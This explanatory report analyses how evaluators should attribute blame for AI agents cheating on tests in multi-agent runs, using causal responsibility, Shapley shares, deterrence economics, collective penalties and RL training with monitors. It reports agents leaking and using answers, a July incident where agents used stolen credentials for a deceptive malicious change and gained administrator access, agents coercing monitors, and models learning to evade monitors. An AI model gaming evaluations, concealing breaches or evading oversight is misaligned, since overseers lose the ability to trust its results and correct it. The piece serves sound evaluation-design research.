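| Agent | Role in the breach | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Originator, who also used the answer | Flagged |
| 2 | Relayer | Nothing submitted to grade |
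| 3 | User | Passed |
| 4 | Exposed but honest, and reporter of the breach | Possibly flagged |
| 5 | Unaware | Passed |

The grader might flag Agent 4 because its transcript contains the leaked answer and a discussion of the cheat. Agent 4 would then get the same mark as the agent that started the breach, even though Agent 4 reported it. Agent 4's pass may still be unsound, but that isn't evidence of misconduct.

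These roles don't show what an agent knew. Agent 2 may have recognised the leaked answer or taken it for another agent's honest result. Agent 3 had even less evidence of the leak, because it found the answer in a script that gave no source for it.

The roles don't cover every way to contribute, since an agent can organise a breach without finding, relaying or using the cheat. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the July board during its active periods. To show this kind of contribution, the graph would also need arrows for instructions.

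Who receives a report also matters. In July, one agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the message on the board, where only other agents would read it.

### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

The usual starting point for deciding who caused something is the but-for test, under which an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If agent 3 would have failed without the script, then under this test agent 1's note, agent 2's copy and agent 3's submission are all causes of the invalid pass.

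The but-for test fails when two agents each do enough on their own to enable a breach. Suppose agents A and B independently find and post the same shortcut, and agent C submits it. Without A's post, C would still have had B's, and vice versa. By this test, neither post caused the invalid pass, even though C could not have cheated this way without at least one of them.

Something similar may have happened in July. Agents posted the method for producing capture strings on two boards, and METR does not know which post came first. If either post had been missing, the method might well have spread from the other.

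Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by asking how many other things would have to change before the action made the difference. If the smallest number of changes is $N$, the degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

An action that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For example, suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

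A's and B's posts each become decisive after one change, the removal of the other's post, so A and B each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. C's submission is decisive without any change, so C has a degree of 1.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with the NESS test, a legal standard that counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. A's post also passes this test, because the post and C's submission were enough together, but C's submission was not enough alone.

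These answers depend on the log of who read what. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that includes only the throws, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0. Similarly, if C opened only A's note, B's post did not cause the invalid pass, although B did exactly what A did.

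### Shapley shares

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, and in the example with A, B and C they add up to 2. To divide responsibility for a single breach among the agents, an evaluator can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the group of agents $S$ is enough to produce the invalid pass, and 0 if it is not. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, and credit the breach to the one whose arrival makes it possible. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the possible orders. For $n$ agents,

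$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of agents that join before agent $i$.

The breach needs C and at least one of A and B. The three agents can join in six orders. In the four orders where C does not come first, A or B has already joined, so C completes the breach. In the other two, C comes first and the second agent completes it. C's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B have 1/6 each.

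| Agent | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

In the five-agent example, agents 1, 2 and 3 were all necessary for agent 3's invalid pass, so each gets a share of 1/3.

### Whether a causal share is blame

If A alone had posted the shortcut, A and C would each have had half the responsibility. B's post cuts A's share from 1/2 to 1/6, although A did nothing differently. With $m$ agents posting the same shortcut, C's share is $m/(m+1)$ and each poster's is $1/(m(m+1))$. With ten posters, C has about 91% and each poster has less than 1%. If these shares measured blame, an agent could reduce its own by persuading others to post the same shortcut.

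The shares also depend on whom the evaluator includes. Suppose the shortcut worked only because the evaluators had left a file exposed. If the evaluators as a group count as a fourth party, they and C each get 5/12, while A and B each fall to 1/12. Whether the evaluators belong in the calculation cannot be settled mathematically.

Causal shares leave out what each agent knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets without knowing it. He has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

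This can reverse the ranking of A and C. Suppose A knew that the shortcut was a cheat, was sure that C would use it, and thought there was a 50% chance that another agent would post it too. A's degree of responsibility would be 1 if no other agent posted it and 1/2 if one did, so its degree of blame is the average, 3/4. If C thought the shortcut was probably a legitimate hint, with only a 10% chance of being a cheat, C's degree of blame is 1/10.

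An evaluator might reply that C should have known better, especially if its instructions prohibited using other agents' answers. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what he believed, but high based on what he should have found out. The definitions do not determine which standard to use, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and the alternatives an agent had out of them.

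Blame in this sense is therefore closer to the ordinary idea of blame than a Shapley share is, but it is harder to measure. An investigator can calculate causal shares from a good log, but to calculate degrees of blame they must estimate what an agent believed, and the agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its beliefs.

### How METR traced the July messages

The July investigation shows how hard it can be to obtain even the basic records. OpenAI initially gave METR and Redwood Research about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and matched only three of those 15 to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and matched six. Most of the agents that wrote the 15 messages were missing from the collection, and the investigators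 had overlooked half of those that were in it.

OpenAI then supplied a much broader set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR again sampled 100 messages and had an AI analyst search for the action that produced each one. The analyst traced 93 messages to the exact action and six more only to an agent. It could not trace the remaining one.

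METR concluded that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. Tracing authorship still worked well once the investigators had nearly all the transcripts. They were unsure at first whether a name on the board referred to one consistent agent, but the fuller records showed that it usually did.

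Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of what these agents did on the board. Some transcripts ended before the agent's last messages. In other cases, a container reset had erased part of the record and the agent's memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about messages it did not remember sending, so an investigator could not have relied on a denial from it.

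Agents could also communicate outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication in the software repository that hosted it, and some agents exchanged files outside that repository. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

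The record of who read each message was much weaker than the record of who wrote it. METR had a model pick out the ten most important messages that an agent read in each stretch of transcript, and it counted a message as read only if the agent did something non-trivial with it. This is a reasonable way to find influential messages but a poor basis for an exposure graph, because it would omit an agent that saw a cheat and gave no visible reaction. Exposure was also hard to define because the agents wrote their messages as folder names, so listing the board's contents could bring up thousands of messages at once.

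METR also relied on AI analysts, which added another source of error. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for tampering with commands missed the tampering by the agent that had founded the main board. The analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them.

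Some mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

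### Automated failure attribution

A separate line of research tests whether models can identify the agent that caused a team to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A model reads the log of a failed task and names the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The decisive mistake is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

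This is a but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, and it also misses agents whose actions duplicate each other. Applied to a breach, it would identify agent 1 in the five-agent example. If A and B both posted the shortcut, it would identify only C, because correcting either post alone would change nothing.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures. Its logs include what each agent received as well as what it produced. The best accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported, and some of the results on TraceElephant, were:

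| Benchmark and records | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The difference between the second and third rows is good evidence for logging what agents read. Models were more than 1.5 times as likely to find the right step when they had the agents' inputs. But even with full records, they named the wrong agent about a third of the time.

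*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can also name the correct agent while blaming the wrong action, because an agent usually acts many times. An evaluator who acts on that answer may hold the correct agent responsible for the wrong action.

Which agent counts as responsible is partly a matter of convention. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to check it lets it through, Zhang and colleagues would normally blame the first agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. People also find these judgments hard. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their cases.

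The accuracy figures come from older models, so current ones may do better. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained for the task, that had already outperformed much larger general models on Who&When. Still, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) found that every method it compared was much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

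Newer benchmarks rely less on people's opinions about what caused a failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers created by replaying the start of a successful attempt and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases where the error turned success into failure, so they knew the cause of each one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested on 1,750 multi-agent cases from this benchmark and left out the single-agent cases because models already got nearly all of them right.

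All of these benchmarks assume that the task failed and that one agent is responsible. When cheating works, the task appears to have succeeded, and several agents or none may be responsible. This probably makes breaches harder to attribute than the benchmark cases, although an agent that opens an answer file may be easier to spot than one that makes a subtle reasoning error.

Giving the model tools can help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run code and tests agreed with people about why coding agents had failed nearly as well as people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.833 versus 0.929). Weaker judges too often blamed a defect in the task and offered plausible defences of the agent, much as METR's analysts sometimes did. Such defences would be especially hard to reject in a run like the July one, where many tasks really were impossible.

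### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

A finished transcript can show that agent 3 read the answer and then submitted it, but even the best judge cannot establish from it that the agent would have failed otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators should test such claims by restoring the agent and its environment to a moment just before the suspected cause, changing only what the agent sees, and letting it continue.

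For agent 3, that means rerunning it from 10:39, several times with the answer in the script and several times without. If it submits the correct answer nine times out of ten with the leak and twice out of ten without it, the leak probably made the difference. If it succeeds equally often either way, it was exposed to the leak but may not have needed it.

Experiments of this kind can reveal large effects. In ChainSWE, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a clean code base and 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier work.

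The restored copy must match the original, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in an agent benchmark, restored each one five times, and continued from it with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

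Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a company's servers, so an investigator would have to compare success rates over many reruns. Another problem in a large swarm is that other agents react to whatever the restored agent does. The test could not be run on most of the agents in the July incident because OpenAI had shut down their model.

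## Penalising one agent or the whole run

An evaluator can drop an unsound result without considering how agents will react. Any further penalty needs another justification, usually that it will reduce cheating. That effect depends partly on whether the penalty applies only to the agent that cheated or to every agent in its run.

### When a penalty can change behaviour

A penalty can discourage cheating through expectation or through training. An agent that expects to lose something if a grader catches it may decide not to cheat. When developers penalise cheating in training, they change the model's weights, and later copies may behave differently even if they never think about graders. Without either effect, a penalty doesn't discourage cheating, because a flag raised after an attempt has ended can't influence that attempt, and a copy that starts fresh the next day doesn't remember it.

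The evidence that agents respond to expected consequences is mixed. The ExploitGym agents clearly did, since they went to great lengths to avoid a disqualification that no grader was going to impose. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested ideas from criminology on several models. One was a "guardian cue", named after the criminologists' term for anyone whose presence discourages an offence. The cue cut cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% of episodes to 75%, but DeepSeek and Qwen models hardly reacted. A threat of shutdown barely changed the cheating rate (67%, compared with 68% without pressure), while repeated failure and criticism raised it to 86%. The researchers chose most of these comparisons after seeing their main results, so the figures are only suggestive.

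*CheatBench* (2026) compared nine agents on several kinds of task. Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or asking for their own work could reduce cheating a lot but didn't end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. Agents that said they suspected the task was testing their honesty cheated no less than the others. This comparison could understate any effect of suspicion, because the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the ones where cheating is easiest.

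The sanctions listed in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) include reward penalties for agents that are still learning, as well as restrictions such as closing a communication channel or removing access to shared memory and tools. Restrictions can work even if the agent is indifferent to them. For example, locking a cheating agent out of the shared folder stops it from leaking more answers.

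### What an agent gains by cheating

Let $g$ be the value to an agent of a pass, $p$ the chance that the grader catches a cheat, and $L$ the penalty if it does. If the agent would otherwise fail, cheating pays when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,L$$

To deter the agent, the penalty has to exceed $g(1-p)/p$. If the grader catches half of all cheats, the penalty must be larger than the gain. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. With METR's best judge, which caught 87% of reward hacking, a penalty of about 15% of the gain would be enough.

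Many evaluators impose no penalty in this sense. Terminal-Bench, for example, changes the score of a flagged attempt to 0, the same score the agent would have got by failing honestly. That makes $L$ zero, so an agent with an impossible task gains by cheating as long as it has any chance of going undetected.

An agent that might pass honestly has more to lose. If its chance of an honest pass is $h$, cheating pays only when

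$$(1-p)\,g - p\,L > h\,g$$

With no extra penalty, this reduces to $1-p > h$. An agent facing METR's judge would gain by cheating only on tasks where its honest pass rate was below 13%, so deterrence is weakest on the hardest tasks.

False flags weaken deterrence further. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because being honest then protects people less from punishment. If the grader flags honest attempts at a rate $a$, cheating raises an agent's expected penalty by only $(p-a)L$. For METR's judge, which flags 5% of honest attempts, that is $0.82L$. A more suspicious judge that caught more cheats (90%) but also flagged 40% of honest attempts would deter less, because cheating would raise the expected penalty by only $0.5L$.

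### Marginal deterrence

A penalty also has to leave an agent with more to lose if it does something worse. In Stigler's example, an offender faces execution for a minor assault as well as for murder, so the penalty gives him no reason to stop at assault. Stigler calls the extra deterrent against the worse crime marginal deterrence.

Suppose an agent has already committed one breach and is considering another that would bring it a gain of $\Delta g$. If the grader catches the second breach with probability $p$ and adds $\Delta L$ to the penalty, the agent holds back only if $p\,\Delta L > \Delta g$. Under a rule that permanently disqualifies an agent, $\Delta L$ is zero for an agent that thinks its disqualification is certain. It will commit any further breach that brings some benefit, even if the benefit goes to other agents. The agents in July that believed they were "poisoned" were in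 this position.

The certainty of the penalty matters as much as its size. An agent that believes it may still go undetected has a reason to stop, because each further breach gives the grader another chance to catch it. If each breach has a 10% chance of detection, an agent that commits ten has a 65% chance of a flag. But an agent that is sure the grader will find its first breach loses nothing by committing nine more.

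Stigler's remedy is to make the expected penalty rise with the gain from the offence. For instance, an evaluator could take away one task's score for reading a leaked answer and impose a harsher penalty for passing the answer on or attacking an outside system. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) studies the case where the authorities monitor every act at the same rate, which resembles a judge reading every transcript. It concludes that penalties for less harmful acts should rise by less than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For agents, that might mean recording a glance at a forbidden folder without penalising it.

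Graduated penalties can't deter further misconduct if the most serious one comes first. If merely seeing a capture string ends an agent's chances, an agent that saw it by accident has as little to lose by misbehaving as one that stole it. Letting an agent that saw the string by accident report what happened and start another task would give it a reason to stay honest.

### The same penalty shared by everyone

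Under a strict run-level rule, one caught cheat voids every result in the run. Consider an honest agent with 99 others, each of which cheats with a chance of 2%. If the grader catches half the cheats, each of the others has a 1% chance of bringing the run down. The chance that none does is

$$0.99^{99} \approx 0.37$$

The honest agent therefore loses its result 63% of the time, even if the grader never wrongly flags an agent.

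Such a harsh rule might seem bound to deter more cheating, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Write $S$ for the chance that the grader catches none of the others, and suppose every agent suffers the penalty $L$ when the run is void. By cheating instead of working honestly, an agent changes its expected payoff by

$$S\,\big[(1-p)\,g - p\,L - h\,g\big]$$

The part in brackets is the same as under the agent-level rule, so cheating is worthwhile in the same cases as before. The only difference is that the agent's choice matters less on average, because in the other 63% of runs it loses whatever it does.

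Lower stakes can make cheating more tempting. Suppose $g$ is 1, $L$ is 2, the grader catches half the cheats and the task is impossible. Under the agent-level rule, an agent that cheats loses 0.5 on average. Under the run-level rule it loses only about 0.18, so a small private benefit, such as stopping work early, could make cheating worthwhile.

A shared penalty can therefore deter cheating more than an individual penalty only if agents care about their peers or police one another. If an agent valued each of its 99 peers' losses at 1% of its own, getting caught would be nearly twice as bad for it under a shared penalty. But an agent that cares about its peers also has a reason to share a leaked answer with them. Most of the case for collective penalties depends on agents policing one another.

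### Teams, borrowers and collective sanctions

Economists have studied group penalties mainly as a response to poor information. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considers workers whose individual efforts an employer can't see. As Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, pay can depend only on total output, because nothing else is observable. Suppose ten workers share their output equally, and effort costs each worker 1 and adds 3 to the total. A worker who makes the effort gets back only 0.3, so it isn't worthwhile, although everyone would be better off if all ten worked.

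Holmstrom's solution is for an outsider to withhold money from the whole team. If the employer pays each worker 3 when output reaches 30 and nothing when it falls short, a worker who shirks saves 1 and loses 3. The workers couldn't easily run this scheme themselves, because after a shortfall they would prefer to share what they had produced.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that, even in theory, the scheme doesn't generally work if the workers dislike risk. Among schemes that pay out everything the team produces, the one that works in the widest range of cases for such workers is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low.

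Holmstrom's argument applies poorly to a run of AI agents. An evaluator with transcripts can often see what each agent did, so it has less need to punish everyone. Cheating also raises the measured output, unlike shirking, so a reward for reaching a target would encourage it. Finally, Holmstrom's scheme works because each worker's effort decides whether the team gets paid, but in the run of 100 agents, the other agents have already determined the outcome 63% of the time, whatever the remaining agent does.

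*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) is about a different problem, in which the employer or lender could get the information but the agents can get it more cheaply. Its main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent to villagers in groups of about five who guaranteed one another's loans. If one member fell behind on repayments, the whole group's credit was at risk. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders recovered about 30–40%.

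In Varian's simplest model, a good borrower turns a loan of 1 into $V$, and a bad one turns it into nothing. The bank interviews one member of each group at a cost $K$ and then lends to all $n$ members or none. If good borrowers associate only with one another, the bank profits whenever $n(V-1) > K$. If $V$ is 2.5 and an interview costs 3, lending to one person isn't worth the interview, but lending to a group of five is.

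A bad borrower can undo this screening by bribing the others to let it in. In Varian's model, good borrowers refuse the bribe only if $V$ is above 2, so honesty has to be very profitable for the screening to work. A cheating agent can offer its peers a similar bribe, because a leaked answer lets a stuck agent pass.

Varian also finds that an employer gains more from a monitor who lowers the cost of the desired action by a dollar than from one who raises the cost of the undesired action by a dollar. In a multi-agent run, an agent that helps its peers find honest solutions might do more good than one that threatens to report cheating.

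Levinson, a law professor, defends collective sanctions in general. He is quoted in *Collective sanctions widely realized* as saying that the members of a group need not be guilty, because the purpose is to motivate people well placed to identify and control the offenders. The same article quotes another law professor, Fletcher, who objects that even real collective guilt would not justify collective punishment. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) adds that even enforcers who sincerely want to deter wrongdoing tend to discount or ignore the costs to the group's members.

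### Field and laboratory evidence

The Grameen Bank differed from conventional lenders in many ways besides joint liability, so its recovery rate doesn't show that joint liability caused its success. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2009) reports two randomised trials that tested the effect directly with a bank in the Philippines. According to *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by the poverty-research network J-PAL, in the first trial the bank converted a random half of its 169 group-lending centres on one island to individual liability, so neighbours no longer guaranteed each other's loans. After three years, borrowers in the converted centres were no more likely to default than those in the other half.

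The first trial might not have shown the benefit of screening, since its borrowers had chosen their groups under the old rule. In the second trial, researchers assigned 68 new communities to group liability, individual liability or a switch from one to the other, and again found no increase in default. Individual liability attracted more new clients and made existing centres 37% less likely to dissolve. But savings fell, and bank officers were less willing to open groups in new areas.

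Giné and Karlan kept the weekly group meetings in both trials, so some social pressure probably remained. The trials are therefore good evidence against the shared penalty, but not against letting borrowers observe one another. An evaluator could similarly let agents see and criticise one another's work without penalising them all when one cheats.

Laboratory evidence doesn't favour collective punishment either. In *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021), people played a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or free-ride on the others' contributions. Punishing the whole group for one free rider was ineffective overall. When players could also punish one another, they cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones. Chapkovski attributes this to resentment, since most players thought the collective rule unfair.

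*Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms* (Heckathorn, 1988) describes three responses that can be rational for a group under collective sanctions: compliance, revolt and passivity. The best response depends partly on the group's size and cohesion. Sanctioning a large, cohesive group is risky, because whatever helps its members enforce a rule could also help them organise against it.

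### Copies of one model

A run lacks several of the conditions that make mutual monitoring plausible among villagers. Villagers choose their partners, but an evaluator decides which agents to launch, often copies of one model. Villagers also want another loan next year, whereas an agent's attempt ends, and what happens to the run affects later copies only if developers train on the outcome.

Agents that share a workspace may know more than the evaluator about what their peers are doing, but it is less clear whether they would use that knowledge to stop a cheat. Honest warnings reduced copying in Vaid's experiments, but mainly before the record marked the cheat as accepted. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) cites earlier work in which overseeing agents failed to flag collusion even though it took place in public channels. In its own experiments, agents used coercive tactics on the agents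 assigned to monitor them.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives agents more power over one another. An agent can report a peer for breaking a rule, and in the simplest version the environment removes every reported agent, who then earns nothing more. The agents compete, so one agent's gain is another's loss. This gives them a good reason to report one another, but also a reason to make false reports. Copies working together have less reason to do either, and a shared penalty gives them a reason not to report violations.

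Resentment may not carry over to agents either. Chapkovski's players cooperated less because they thought the rule was unfair, but that is no reason to expect a language model to do the same. The weak results from human groups therefore don't prove that collective penalties would fail with agents.

The best incentive argument for a run-level rule also relies on the copies being similar. The 37% figure assumes that agents decide independently. If 100 copies always made the same choice, an honest agent would have only honest peers and would never be penalised for another agent's cheating. If they all cheated, and the grader caught each one half the time, it would almost certainly catch at least one and penalise the whole run, so even a small penalty could deter them.

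Penalising the whole run works only if an agent expects its copies to choose as it does, or if developers train the model on the outcomes of whole runs. The copies must also be very similar. In the July runs, copies of one model made different choices about whether to join the attack, so the assumption of similarity holds only in part.

### Reasons to hide a breach

A shared penalty gives agents opposite incentives before and after a breach. Suppose an honest agent has earned a pass and a peer is about to cheat. If the run would otherwise avoid the penalty, the cheating will lower the honest agent's expected payoff by $p(g+L)$, so the honest agent has a good reason to talk the peer out of it.

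Once the peer has cheated, the honest agent does better by keeping quiet. If it reports the cheat, the evaluator voids the run and the agent gets $-L$. If it stays silent, it gets $(1-p)g - pL$ on average. Silence is therefore worth more by

$$(1-p)(g+L)$$

With $g$ and $L$ both 1 and a 50% chance of detection, the witness gains 1 by staying silent, as much as the pass itself is worth. If the evaluator raises $L$ to 3 to discourage cheating, that gain doubles. Under an agent-level rule, the witness keeps its pass whether or not it reports, so even a small reward could be enough to make it report.

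Under a shared penalty, an honest agent might help hide the cheat rather than just stay silent, because it has a reason to do whatever lowers the chance of detection. In July, agents that had never seen their capture strings would have had the same reason.

An evaluator could waive the shared penalty for an agent that reports a breach. This removes the reason to stay silent, but only if agents know about the exemption, believe it will be applied and can reach the evaluator. It also makes the penalty less collective, since the evaluator has to judge the reporting agent's case separately.

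### One flag among several training attempts

Training is where flags can most reliably change behaviour, because it doesn't depend on what an agent expects. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model's weights so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at one problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

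$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

Suppose that four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that one of the two passes is a cheat. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so both passes have an advantage of 1. If a grader flags the cheat and the developer sets its reward to 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The honest pass then has an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or 1.73. The developer could also filter the cheat out, leaving three attempts to compare:

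| Attempt | No flag | Flagged pass set to 0 | Flagged pass filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Cheating pass | 1.00 | −0.58 | No effect |
| Each failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

One flag changed the weight of all four attempts, even though the agents never interacted. The effect is just as strong when the grader is wrong. If it flags the honest pass and misses the cheating attempt, the cheating attempt gets the 1.73.

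When all the agents in a run share one reward, a flag on any of them affects the whole team. Suppose four runs of 100 agents earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If one flag voids the first run, all 100 of its agents get an advantage of −0.58, including any that worked honestly. All 100 agents in the other successful run get 1.73, including any whose cheating the grader missed. Over many runs, the undeserved penalties on honest agents should average out, but the model learns more slowly because each flag carries so little information about which agent cheated.

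Individual rewards bring other problems. Anderson warns that agents rewarded for their own contributions to a joint task may learn to claim false credit or hide their work so that others can't take it. Training for cooperation also has risks. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator helped make the July agents defer to one another.

### Penalising or filtering flagged attempts

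*Steering RL Training* compares penalties and filtering in an experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve programming problems, but it could also pass by replacing the function that tested its code. It almost never did this at first, but after ordinary training it cheated 79% of the time.

The researchers then used several monitors to flag cheating during training, and either subtracted the value of a pass from each flagged attempt or filtered the attempt out. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and filtering reduced it to 0.9%. Filtering was less effective because the model kept writing correct programs that also tried to replace the test function, and the monitor didn't flag these. A filtered attempt also has no effect on the weights, while a penalty makes the model less likely to repeat the attempt.

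Penalties also protected against cheating better than filtering did when monitors were imperfect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, about half the verdicts during training were wrong, though it caught around 85–95% of the cheating. The penalty still gave some protection, while two of the three filtered runs ended up cheating. But penalties hurt the model's programming more when the monitor was inaccurate, presumably because they discouraged honest methods as well as cheating. With equally accurate monitors, filtering scored about 2 percentage points higher on programming.

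These comparisons used three training runs per condition, and the results varied a lot. A penalty based on a monitor with 90% accuracy left cheating at an average of 15% because one run went wrong. A different monitor, which read the model's internal activity and was only 80% accurate, brought cheating to 0%.

A penalty can also be too small. If cheating still earns more than the group's average reward after penalties, training reinforces it, even if the monitor catches most cheats. This is the agent's inequality with the group's average reward in place of the honest alternative. If the penalty only cancels the pass and the monitor catches 87% of cheats, cheating earns 0.13 on average, which is above the group's average if honest attempts pass only 5% of the time.

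Filtering can fail when a monitor removes too many attempts, because any cheat it misses then has more influence among the few that remain. Filtering out whole runs would make this problem worse, discarding 63% of the runs in the example with 100 agents. If the agents cheated independently, missed cheats would make up about 1% of the remaining attempts, the same share as if the developer had removed only the flagged attempts. Discarding whole runs makes the data cleaner only if cheating clusters, so that the other agents in a flagged run are more likely to have cheated.

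*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports that a good penalty can increase honest work as well as reduce cheating. When Qwen3-8B trained without a penalty, 82–91% of its passes were cheats, and 5–8% of its attempts were honest passes. With the most effective penalty, 1.5% of passes were cheats and 30.8% of attempts were honest passes. A simpler monitor based on the words in an attempt failed because the model learned to evade it.

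Penalties can thus teach a model to conceal its cheating instead of giving it up. *Steering RL Training* found signs of this too. In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training, although there were too few such runs to be sure of the reason. Anderson expects the same pressure in teams, where agents might learn to cooperate to hide misconduct from a grader. A developer who has trained a model against a monitor can't assume that the monitor is still as accurate on that model.

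## What flags do to the reported score

Even if a flag leads to no penalty and has no effect on training, the evaluator still has to decide how to count the flagged attempt. Suppose that in a run of 100 attempts, 20 pass honestly, 10 pass with a cheating flag and 70 fail. The score depends on what happens to the 10:

| Treatment of flagged passes | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 30% | How often did agents satisfy the scorer by any means? |
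| Count them as failures | 20% | How often did agents pass by permitted means? |
| Drop them | 22.2% (20 of 90) | How often did the unflagged attempts pass? |
| Void the run | None | Can this run measure ability at all? |

Evaluators usually want to know how often the agents would have passed if they had been unable to cheat. The answer is 20% if the 10 would all have failed, 22.2% if they would have passed as often as the other 90, and 30% if they would all have passed. The true figure should therefore lie between 20% and 30%, provided that the flags are right and the other 90 results are sound.

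Dropping flagged attempts can mislead because agents often cheat when they are stuck. Suppose the 100 attempts were split evenly between easy and hard tasks, with all the honest passes on easy tasks and all the cheating on hard ones. The honest pass rate is then 40% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, or 20% overall. Dropping the 10 cheating attempts raises the overall rate to 22.2% only because fewer hard attempts remain in the total.

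An evaluator can get a more accurate score by closing the loophole and rerunning the flagged attempts, as Anthropic did with 11 BrowseComp problems. The rerun lowered the score by 0.24 points. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.88 points and understated what the agents could do.

Voiding the run makes sense when nobody can tell which passes are sound, however the evaluator turns flags into a verdict on the run. A void run has no score, which is different from a score of zero.

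### Cheats that fail

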